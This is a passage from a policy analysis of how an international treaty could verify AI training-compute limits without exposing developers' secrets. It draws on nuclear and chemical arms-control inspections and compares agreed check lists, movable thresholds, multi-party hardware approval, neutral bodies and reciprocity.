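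The zero-knowledge protocol scores zero on both parts if the host is honest and the equipment is perfect, because the inspector gets the expected pattern of counts whatever is in the container. Real equipment is imperfect. Philippe and colleagues, for example, had errors of up to 2 per cent in the counts they loaded beforehand.

An inspector usually learns less from each repeated measurement of the same object, but the total learned still rises. Macdonald and Kemp simulated 10,000 warheads with up to 100 measurements each. Their measure of learning had a correlation of 0.88 with the accuracy of the inspector's estimates, compared with 0.45 for ordinary entropy. The difference was greatest when the host scrambled the data with a secret key. The inspector then became more and more confident of a wrong value, which registered as learning when measured by entropy.

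### Neutron counts under the INF Treaty and New START

Inspectors have taken neutron readings near real missiles, but under rules that limited the readings to simple questions. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. The Soviet Union kept both in closed canisters and had moved SS-25s into some former SS-20 bases, so American inspectors needed to tell them apart without opening the canisters.

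Inspectors told the two missiles apart by counting neutrons along the outside. Three warheads give a different pattern from one, and the two sides had taken reference readings on both missiles. A memorandum of agreement fixed the equipment and the procedure, and a joint body, the Special Verification Commission, could agree on changes. The inspectors saw the counts without a barrier. The detectors did not record neutron energies, which would have revealed much more about the warheads. The Trilateral experts later looked for an instrument that could also be used without a barrier, but could not find one, because a crude count could separate one warhead from three but could not show that a container held weapons-grade plutonium.

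New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons from 2011 to 2026, used neutron counts sparingly. Yan and Glaser (2015) explain in *Nuclear Warhead Verification* that treaties between the two countries have mostly counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles and bombers that carry them. During a New START visit, inspectors could choose a deployed missile and count the objects on its front end, which the host could cover. If the host said an object was not a warhead, the inspectors could hold a neutron detector near it and compare the reading with the natural background.

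The detector was therefore used only on objects that the host declared to contain no nuclear material, so an honest host had nothing to hide from it. The treaty's protocol set the procedure, and a Bilateral Consultative Commission could adjust the technical details. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

### Chemical software with a short list

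Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit commercial factories, whose owners worry about trade secrets. A standard laboratory instrument separates a sample into its chemicals and breaks each one into fragments, and the pattern of fragments identifies the chemical. The full results would therefore list everything in the sample, revealing a company's private recipe.

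Inspection software used by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares each sample's chemical fingerprint with a library of chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention. In its "blinded" mode, it shows inspectors only the matches. The member states control the library, because their Executive Council must approve new entries. Inspectors can ask for samples from particular points in the plant, and the factory's staff normally take them. The OPCW has used sampling in routine inspections of commercial plants since 2006.

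This is the closest of these precedents to a check on a training run, because a general instrument collects everything and a program controls what is released. It has the same weakness as the list of forbidden configurations. If somebody slipped a company's new catalyst into the library, a match would disclose a trade secret while looking like an ordinary result. This is difficult to do because many governments, some of them competitors, must approve the library.

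A fixed list can also leave out dangerous items. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, but its list of the most dangerous chemicals did not include them until June 2020, two years after somebody used one to poison a former spy in Salisbury. The Convention has a fairly quick procedure for such technical changes. The Executive Council recommends a change, which passes unless a member state objects within 90 days. If one does, the full conference of members decides.

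### Restrictions during a test-ban inspection

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 allows inspectors to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of a nuclear explosion. At least 30 of the 51 Executive Council members would have to approve the search. The treaty's protocol lists the permitted techniques, including visual observation, radiation measurements, sampling and seismic monitoring for aftershocks. Drilling needs a further vote.

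Within that list, the inspectors may decide where to look, but the host may restrict what they measure at sensitive places. It can limit radiation measurements to the presence or absence of the types and energies of radiation relevant to the inspection, and it can limit sample analysis in the same way. A host that refuses access must try to satisfy the inspectors by some other means.

These restrictions state a purpose and leave the details to the people on site. This suits a search of unknown ground, where nobody can list the questions in advance, but it can cause arguments about what is relevant while the evidence decays. No country has tested the arrangement in a real inspection, because the treaty is not in force. Nine of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Inspectors have practised in large exercises, including ones in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in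 2014.

### What inspectors have really used

| Measurement | Who fixed it | What inspectors could still choose | What they saw | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment monitor | Six states, the IAEA and Euratom | When to arrive | One of three messages | Approved for IAEA inspections |
| Plutonium attributes | American, Russian and IAEA experts | When to run an agreed test | Red or green lights | Demonstrated in 1999, 2000 and 2009 |
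| Zero-knowledge comparison | Both sides | Angle, energy, pairing of detectors | Neutron counts that should all match | Laboratory test on metal cubes |
| INF neutron count | The United States and the Soviet Union | Which declared site to visit | Neutron counts | Real inspections |
| New START neutron count | The United States and Russia | Which site and missile | Neutron counts from objects declared non-nuclear | Real inspections |
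| Chemical analysis | Member states of the Convention | Where to take samples | Names of listed chemicals | Real inspections |
| Test-ban radiation survey | The treaty, with limits set by the host | Where to look | Relevant radiation, present or absent | Exercises only |

In real inspections, the secrets were easier to protect. Some measurements put commercial information at risk, some recorded too little to reveal a warhead's secrets, and some were taken of objects declared harmless. No agreement has yet relied on an information barrier to measure a classified weapon component. A verifier of training runs would need something closer to that, since the trusted cluster reads the whole transcript.

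### Where the comparison with training runs fails

A neutron counter can only count neutrons. To learn the shape of a component, an inspector would need different equipment, and the host would see it arrive. In a trusted cluster, a verifier could change the measurement by editing one line of code. The physical limits of the equipment helped fix the measurement in nuclear inspections. For AI, the approved program alone has to fix it, as the software does in chemical inspections.

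The Trilateral hosts chose which plutonium to submit and agreed to minimum thresholds they knew it would exceed. By contrast, a limit on training compute has to cover runs that developers would rather not submit, so verdicts will vary and natural learning will not be zero.

A template makes sense for warheads because those of one type are nearly identical. A new AI model has no reference copy, and its developer's advantage lies in being different from other developers. One part of Shavit's scheme, repeating a stretch of training, does resemble the template check, because an honest prover passes whichever stretch the verifier picks, just as an honest host passes at every measurement angle. Checks on compute, data or training methods lack this property.

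The ratio of 0.1 was as good a test in 2009 as in 1999 because weapons plutonium had not changed, but a compute limit or a definition of reinforcement learning could be out of date within a year. So the Convention's 90-day procedure may be a better model for AI than a treaty commission that needs both sides to agree, though a developer would want to know that each new question had passed the same review as the old ones.

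Reciprocity may not carry over to AI inspections either. American officials had a reason to accept fair limits on inspectors, because Russian officials would soon inspect American sites under the same rules. Two governments that both have leading AI developers would have the same reason, but a government with no such developer could demand intrusive checks and never face them.

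## How a treaty could limit AI checks to an agreed list

An AI treaty could include an *agreed list*, an annex that sets out in advance every check a verifier may run, along with each check's threshold and conditions of use.

Hardware can help enforce such a list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that confidential computing could restrict a machine to code that both parties have approved. Deciding what to approve is harder, because a verifier can turn a legitimate check into a way to learn secrets by changing any one of several details. The treaty therefore has to specify all of them in advance.

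### A sample entry for a compute limit

The wording below is only an illustration of what an entry could contain:

> **Entry 1: Limit on training compute.** This check counts the additions and multiplications that the chips carried out in all training steps of the model, including the steps of any earlier model whose weights it started from. It does not count operations that other models used to write training text. The program compares the uncorrected total with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The check uses two programs, one that repeats stretches of training and one that counts operations, with the hashes 7c1e… and a40b…. The hashes cover every file the programs read except the transcript. The counting program takes the list of training steps and the settings that determine the operations in each step, and the repeating program takes the records of the chosen stretches. The verifier supplies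 no other input. The cluster repeats 20 stretches, selected by a random number that both parties generate after the prover has handed over its hashes. One tolerance applies to all models. The output is "pass" or "fail", given at a fixed time after the check begins, and every abnormal ending counts as "fail". Each model is checked once, within 30 days of the end of training, and all parties receive the verdict. A "fail" opens consultations between the parties, and no party may use a verdict for any other purpose. No program outside this annex may read the transcript.

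The last line closes the list. Without it, the entry would restrict two programs and leave the verifier free to run others. The numbered items each rule out tricks that a verifier could otherwise try:

| Item | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Counting pre-training alone, or counting synthetic text under one version of the rule and not another, then subtracting |
| Threshold | Searching for the total by moving the limit, or hiding the move in a 1.07 "overhead" factor |
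| Code | Adding a condition on the hidden width, or editing a settings file, after the prover's review |
| Inputs | Demanding a "reward model" field, or supplying a list of forbidden configurations |
| Sampling | Picking the stretch where the learning rate peaked, or setting a stricter tolerance for wide models |
| Outputs | Revealing an unusual layer through an "unsupported configuration" message |
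| Runs | Sharing out eight questions among eight allies, or recording the week in which a run crosses a reporting threshold |
| Use | Asking questions freely because neither answer has consequences |

If the verifier alone picked the random number that selects which stretches to check, it could try many numbers until the stretches it wanted to see came up. Instead, each side commits to a secret number by sharing a hash of it. Once both hashes are in, the sides reveal their numbers and add them together. Neither can control the sum, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. Checking 20 random stretches gives a nearly two-thirds chance of catching a prover who forged 50 of 1,000, up from 40 per cent with ten.

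If every crash counts as a "fail", a compliant developer with an unusual model could fail the check, so the prover should try both programs on invented models before training starts.

The limit of one check per model matters less for the cap than for a reporting threshold. No developer may exceed the cap, so a compliant run passes whenever it is checked. But developers may lawfully cross a reporting threshold, and repeated checks against it would reveal how fast they were training.

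The clause on use is the weakest, because no treaty can make a government forget what it has learned. A treaty can still make probing awkward by requiring the verifier to open formal consultations after every "fail", where it would have to explain why it expected that result.

Even a perfect check on the list reveals the agreed verdict, and when a run is close to the limit, that verdict can still hint at the hidden width. The prover accepts this leak by agreeing to the rule.

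### A closed list

The strictest design allows changes to the list only by amending the treaty. Its main advantage is that reviewers can study all the checks together. If the list has five pass/fail checks that each run once per model, a verifier can see at most 32 combinations of verdicts. The prover's experts can go through every combination and find pairs of checks that reveal a secret, such as the checks on total compute and pre-training compute that together bounded post-training compute. They can't do this if someone may add a sixth check next year. The list also has to be short, since 20 checks could produce about a million combinations.

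Even if a treaty limits checks to an agreed list, information can leak. The approved code may contain a flaw that the reviewers missed, and verdicts on runs near a limit still reveal something about those runs.

An agreed list mainly disadvantages the verifier, because a prover can read it and plan around it. Entry 1 leaves out the compute that other models use to write training text. A developer near the limit could shift much of the work to a large model by having it write careful training examples, then train a new model on them. The compute count would be accurate, but the rule would not serve its purpose.

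*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a related trick, in which a developer hides the results of an earlier computation in data that a new run takes in from outside. The paper proposes either having an auditor explain where the data came from or making the developer wait before using it. If each run had to stop at 10²⁶ operations and a restart took three months, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷. But if the treaty's negotiators had not thought of this trick, a closed list of checks would not include the delay, and inspectors could see the developer using the trick but have no permitted way to respond.

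Checks that classify the work a chip is doing are even easier to game, because a prover willing to cheat openly can keep adjusting its program until it passes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests periodically updating the classifier and running the new version on old logs, so that a secret cheat would have to fool every later version too. But keeping a classifier secret from a state would be difficult, and some agreements depend on openness.

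Running new checks on old records deters cheating, but it also makes it easy to ask new questions about a finished model, and Entry 1 forbids it. One compromise would allow new checks only on records more than, say, two years old, when many design choices have lost their value. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* similarly suggests giving regulators delayed access to logs. However, some cheaters would benefit for two years before anyone caught them.

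Thresholds also go out of date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats the size of a training run as a rough stand-in for risk, and lists better algorithms and training spread over many sites among the main difficulties for verification. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year. After three years, a run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations would produce a model as capable as one that once needed 10²⁶, and would easily pass Entry 1. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model used fewer than X operations does not show that the rule achieves its purpose, and that showing this takes a separate analysis.

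Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the 1997 inspection protocols for chemical weapons still largely hold because the weapons haven't fundamentally changed. They estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months and expect that AI inspection protocols would need continuous revision.

A check's age also affects how much it reveals about the prover's secrets. If a reporting threshold starts far above every training run and every leading model eventually exceeds it, the verdicts reveal most in the years between, when some runs exceed it and others don't.

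### Thresholds that move within a range

A treaty could fix everything in Entry 1 except the threshold. The parties might allow thresholds from 0.5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ operations in steps of 0.1 × 10²⁶, which makes 16 possible settings. They could then adjust for moderate progress in algorithms without changing the code.

If the verifier could choose the threshold for each check, it could place any run's total in one of 17 intervals with at most five checks. To prevent that, the treaty would need three further conditions: the threshold changes at most once a year, each new threshold applies to every party, and it covers only runs that start after the change. Each run is then checked against a single threshold, which reveals at most one bit about its total. The prover also knows the threshold before it starts training, so it can plan a run that passes comfortably.

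An agreed list of checks still leaves a verifier one way to probe for secrets. If it expects a rival's next training run to take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, it can press for a reporting threshold of exactly that size. It gets only one try and has to persuade other parties to accept the number, but it may learn a full bit of information about whether the run reaches the threshold.

If progress is fast, the threshold will reach the bottom of the range. A threshold that started at 2 × 10²⁶ and halved each year, as imagined above, would get there after two years. Negotiators could choose a wider range, but that would give a verifier more freedom to pick thresholds that could reveal a developer's secrets.

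The European Union's AI Act already includes a threshold that officials can change, though the Act is a law for companies rather than a treaty and relies on reporting, with no trusted cluster. According to *Article 51*, a page of the European Commission's official guide to the Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such models fall into a class with extra obligations. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does so by *delegated act*, a measure it adopts itself under powers in the Act.

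The Act therefore limits the Commission by requiring a reason, but sets no upper or lower bound on the number. The Commission can also decide to place a model in the same class because of its capabilities or impact, so training just below 10²⁵ may not keep a model out. This is a sensible response to gaming, but in a treaty between rivals, a power to judge individual models on broad criteria would bring back the open-ended questions that the list was meant to exclude.

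A regulator with the power to change a threshold may not use it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold in the official text was still 10²⁵.

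The EU also specifies what its officials must include in requests to AI developers. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for documents or information from a developer of general-purpose models must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*, this provision applies from 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, a request for access to the model itself, possibly including its source code, must also state its reasons.

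The Commission's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, faces a stricter test. Under the panel's rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office*, at least a third of the members must authorise a request. The request must show that a refusal would prevent the panel's expert from doing the task, and must justify the amount, scope and detail of the information requested.

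These rules give much less protection than a predicate would. The Commission may ask for any additional information it needs to assess compliance, and it receives the documents themselves, so it can learn the exact training compute and much else. Stating a purpose creates a record and gives the developer something specific to dispute, but it does not limit what an official can infer from a document.

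A treaty could require anyone who proposes a new check to state which rule it serves and what cheating it would catch.

### New checks that several parties must approve

The parties could agree on a procedure for adding checks instead of fixing every check in advance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could enforce such a procedure. A *guarantee processor*, which would ideally be open source, sits beside each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors the data and instructions that pass in and out. It can sign statements such as "this model took less than X operations to train" without revealing the exact total. Whoever sets X decides what the statement reveals, so the rules for updating the processor's program are as important as the enclosure.

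*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets out the update procedure in code. The processor holds the public keys of *n* authorised parties, and a new program needs signatures from *k* of them:

1. The processor computes the hash of the proposed program.
2. It ignores signatures from anyone who is not on its list, and counts each party only once.
3. It checks every remaining signature against the hash and that party's public key.
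4. It accepts the program as soon as it has *k* valid signatures, and otherwise rejects it.

The number of signatures required can depend on the change. With seven states, for example, an agreement might require six signatures to replace the whole program but only four to change a parameter, such as a threshold, within a set range. The smaller majority makes updates quicker, but it also makes it easier for a verifier to set a threshold that targets a particular party.

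*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a simple way to do this for rules that the chips enforce themselves. A small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign each new program. Every version expires after a period such as three months, so nobody can keep running the old rules by ignoring an update. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a majority can extend the current one. Without that option, a single approver could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

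Requiring unanimous approval protects a prover well, because the prover can veto any question it dislikes. It also slows decisions, since any new rule has to satisfy the approver least worried about the risk, and a larger group is likely to include one even less worried. Blocs of smaller states could share one place among the approvers, which would give them a say without adding many vetoes.

Requiring signatures from only some of the states, such as five of seven, makes it faster to approve a check, but it lets those five approve one that the other two oppose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one state, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. A majority could also target one state by approving a check on a training method that only its developers use,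 and present it as a safety check.

Like any refusal, a veto can reveal information. If a state approves checks on nine training methods and blocks the tenth, other states will wonder whether its developers use the tenth. If several states vote, publishing only the outcome would hide who objected, but with only two states it would be clear which one did.

Signatures also have loopholes. All the approvers might sign a stricter program while a few of them secretly sign an extension of the old one and keep using it in some data centres. Processors running on the extension could not detect that a newer version existed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring chips to report which version they run and keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, though the details need more research.

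The parties might prefer to rule out some questions so that no future majority could ask them. This was part of the original idea for the hardware, but Petrie and colleagues think it is probably infeasible in early versions. It would need a formal language for writing rules, a precise definition in that language of what to forbid, and a bottom layer of software that is correct from the start, because nobody could update it. For compliance checks, software enforcing a ban on "questions about hidden width" would also have to detect a comparison disguised as a memory test. Petrie and colleagues add that those with the power to set rules may not want to limit that power.

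A state can avoid binding rules by using the hardware only to verify claims. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* stresses that the user would then always know what it was verifying and could refuse an improper demand. This protects the user from unexpected checks, but the treaty still needs an agreed list of checks to establish which demands are improper.

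### Checks written by a neutral body

The parties could have an organisation with no AI developer of its own draft the checks, test them on invented transcripts and revise them as technology changed, within limits set by the treaty. Its staff would have little reason to want to learn the hidden width of a developer's model.

Past treaties offer some evidence on when states accept such bodies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 agreements from 1959 to 2015, in work that began at a two-day research event in April 2026. They distinguish inspectors sent by the parties themselves from inspectors who work for an institution:

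| Type of treaty | Who inspected |
|---|---|
| Between two parties | The parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time, and institutions did so 4.9 per cent of the time |
| Between many parties | Institutions inspected 47.4 per cent of the time |

Two governments can organise mutual visits, but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states find it harder to dismiss an institution's findings as political. Institutions also used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. The researchers recommend a new organisation for a multilateral AI treaty, with continuous monitoring of things like power grids and chip exports, and on-site inspections as a second layer.

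These figures cover who carried out inspections but not whether institutions asked fairer questions. An institution's inspectors may also work from a list that governments control, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The pattern offers little reassurance about the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, because an agreement between only those two would fall in the group where institutions were rare.

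Staffing would be difficult too. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. People able to spot a probe in verification code could work for the developers instead. Those who did become inspectors might come from a developer, or take a good knowledge of the secret tests back to one.

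Having a neutral body write the checks removes much of the motive to use them to probe for secrets, but honest programmers can still write checks that reveal secrets by accident. Member states might also propose plausible new checks, and the body may not recognise which ones a state designed to expose a rival's secrets.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection automatically, because states have historically been reluctant to accuse a violator that has a powerful protector. This would remove politics from the decision, but it could easily let unlisted questions back in, because somebody has to define "unusual". That definition is a predicate with a threshold, so the annex would need to list the trigger like any other check.

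### Running each check on the party that proposed it

Another approach is reciprocity, in which a party may propose almost any check, but the cluster also runs it on that party's own training run, and both sides see both verdicts. A government that wants to know whether a rival's hidden width is above 8,960 must reveal the same fact about its own leading model. If both governments guard the same secrets, neither gains much by probing, because it reveals the same kind of information it learns.

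The rule would have to specify which of the proposer's runs is checked, or the proposer would submit an unimportant old model. The natural choice is its largest run of the past year. The proposer would then have to keep a full transcript, go through the same hashing and repetition as the prover, and bear the burden of a second check.

This arrangement also catches honest mistakes. If a forgery test rejects the proposer's own genuine transcript, or crashes on its unusual layers, the proposer has a strong reason to withdraw the test. The arrangement might be particularly useful for secret tests that the prover can't read.

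Equal treatment doesn't always mean equal cost, however. Suppose the proposer's models are known to be small, so the rival is already 95 per cent sure that their width is at most 8,960. When the cluster confirms this, the rival learns

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{0.95} \approx 0.07 \text{ bit},$$

while the proposer, who had no idea about the rival's width, learns a full bit. A government whose leading developers publish their models' weights pays nothing at all for a question about architecture, because the answer is public.

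Reciprocity protects least against checks that test a guess about the prover's secrets. A check based on a leaked document returns the expected "no" on the proposer's own run, which reveals nothing new, but a "yes" on the prover's run confirms the document. A poisoned classifier that reacts to one text collection would likewise reveal nothing new about its author's run.

The parties could make the exchange of secrets fairer by letting the prover ask a question in return, but this would not reduce the amount of secret information exchanged. It might do little to reassure a developer whose government had traded away its secrets. The method is also no use to a domestic regulator, which has no training runs to submit.

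### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Who can change a check | Main cost | Probes that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Nobody, without a treaty amendment | Provers design around old checks | Flaws the reviewers missed, verdicts on runs near a limit |
| Movable thresholds | A majority, within a range | The range runs out | One well-aimed threshold per run |
| Joint approval | All approvers, or *k* of *n* | Delay and vetoes | Disguised questions, clues from a veto, and under *k* of *n*, questions aimed at an outvoted state |
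| Neutral body | Its staff | Recruitment, and trust in the staff | Accidental leaks, questions suggested by a member state |
| Reciprocity | Any party that accepts the check itself | The proposer's own secrets | Tests of a guess, questions whose answer is already public for the proposer |

The designs can be combined. For two rival states, the safest arrangement is probably a short list of checks, with thresholds that change once a year and a rule that both states must approve any new entry. Reciprocity would add some protection if both have leading developers with secrets to lose, but it can't replace the list because it fails against the questions a well-informed spy would ask.

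A check added to the list, like a new threshold, should apply only to training runs that begin after its approval. Otherwise a verifier would have an incentive to wait until it heard a rumour about a finished model, then propose the check that would settle it. This rule delays the response to a newly discovered way of evading the checks by at least one training run. The parties could allow an exception for a suspected violation, but only if opening an old transcript required more signatures than adding an ordinary check.

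### What governments have agreed so far

No AI agreement between governments in force appears to contain a verification predicate, and the best-known negotiation is not close to producing one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 the two countries announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. Neither quoted passage mentions checking the other side's training runs.

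InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement between the US and China, notes that even for the incident channel, the two sides have not specified which incidents would justify using it or what information each would share.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two governments to set up a system for notifying each other of incidents, not comprehensive rules on AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. That threshold might become the first number in a US–Chinese arrangement on AI, but if an incident crossed it, the country where it happened would notify the other, and no program would read anyone's confidential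 records.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Triolo was more hopeful that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but thought its survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.
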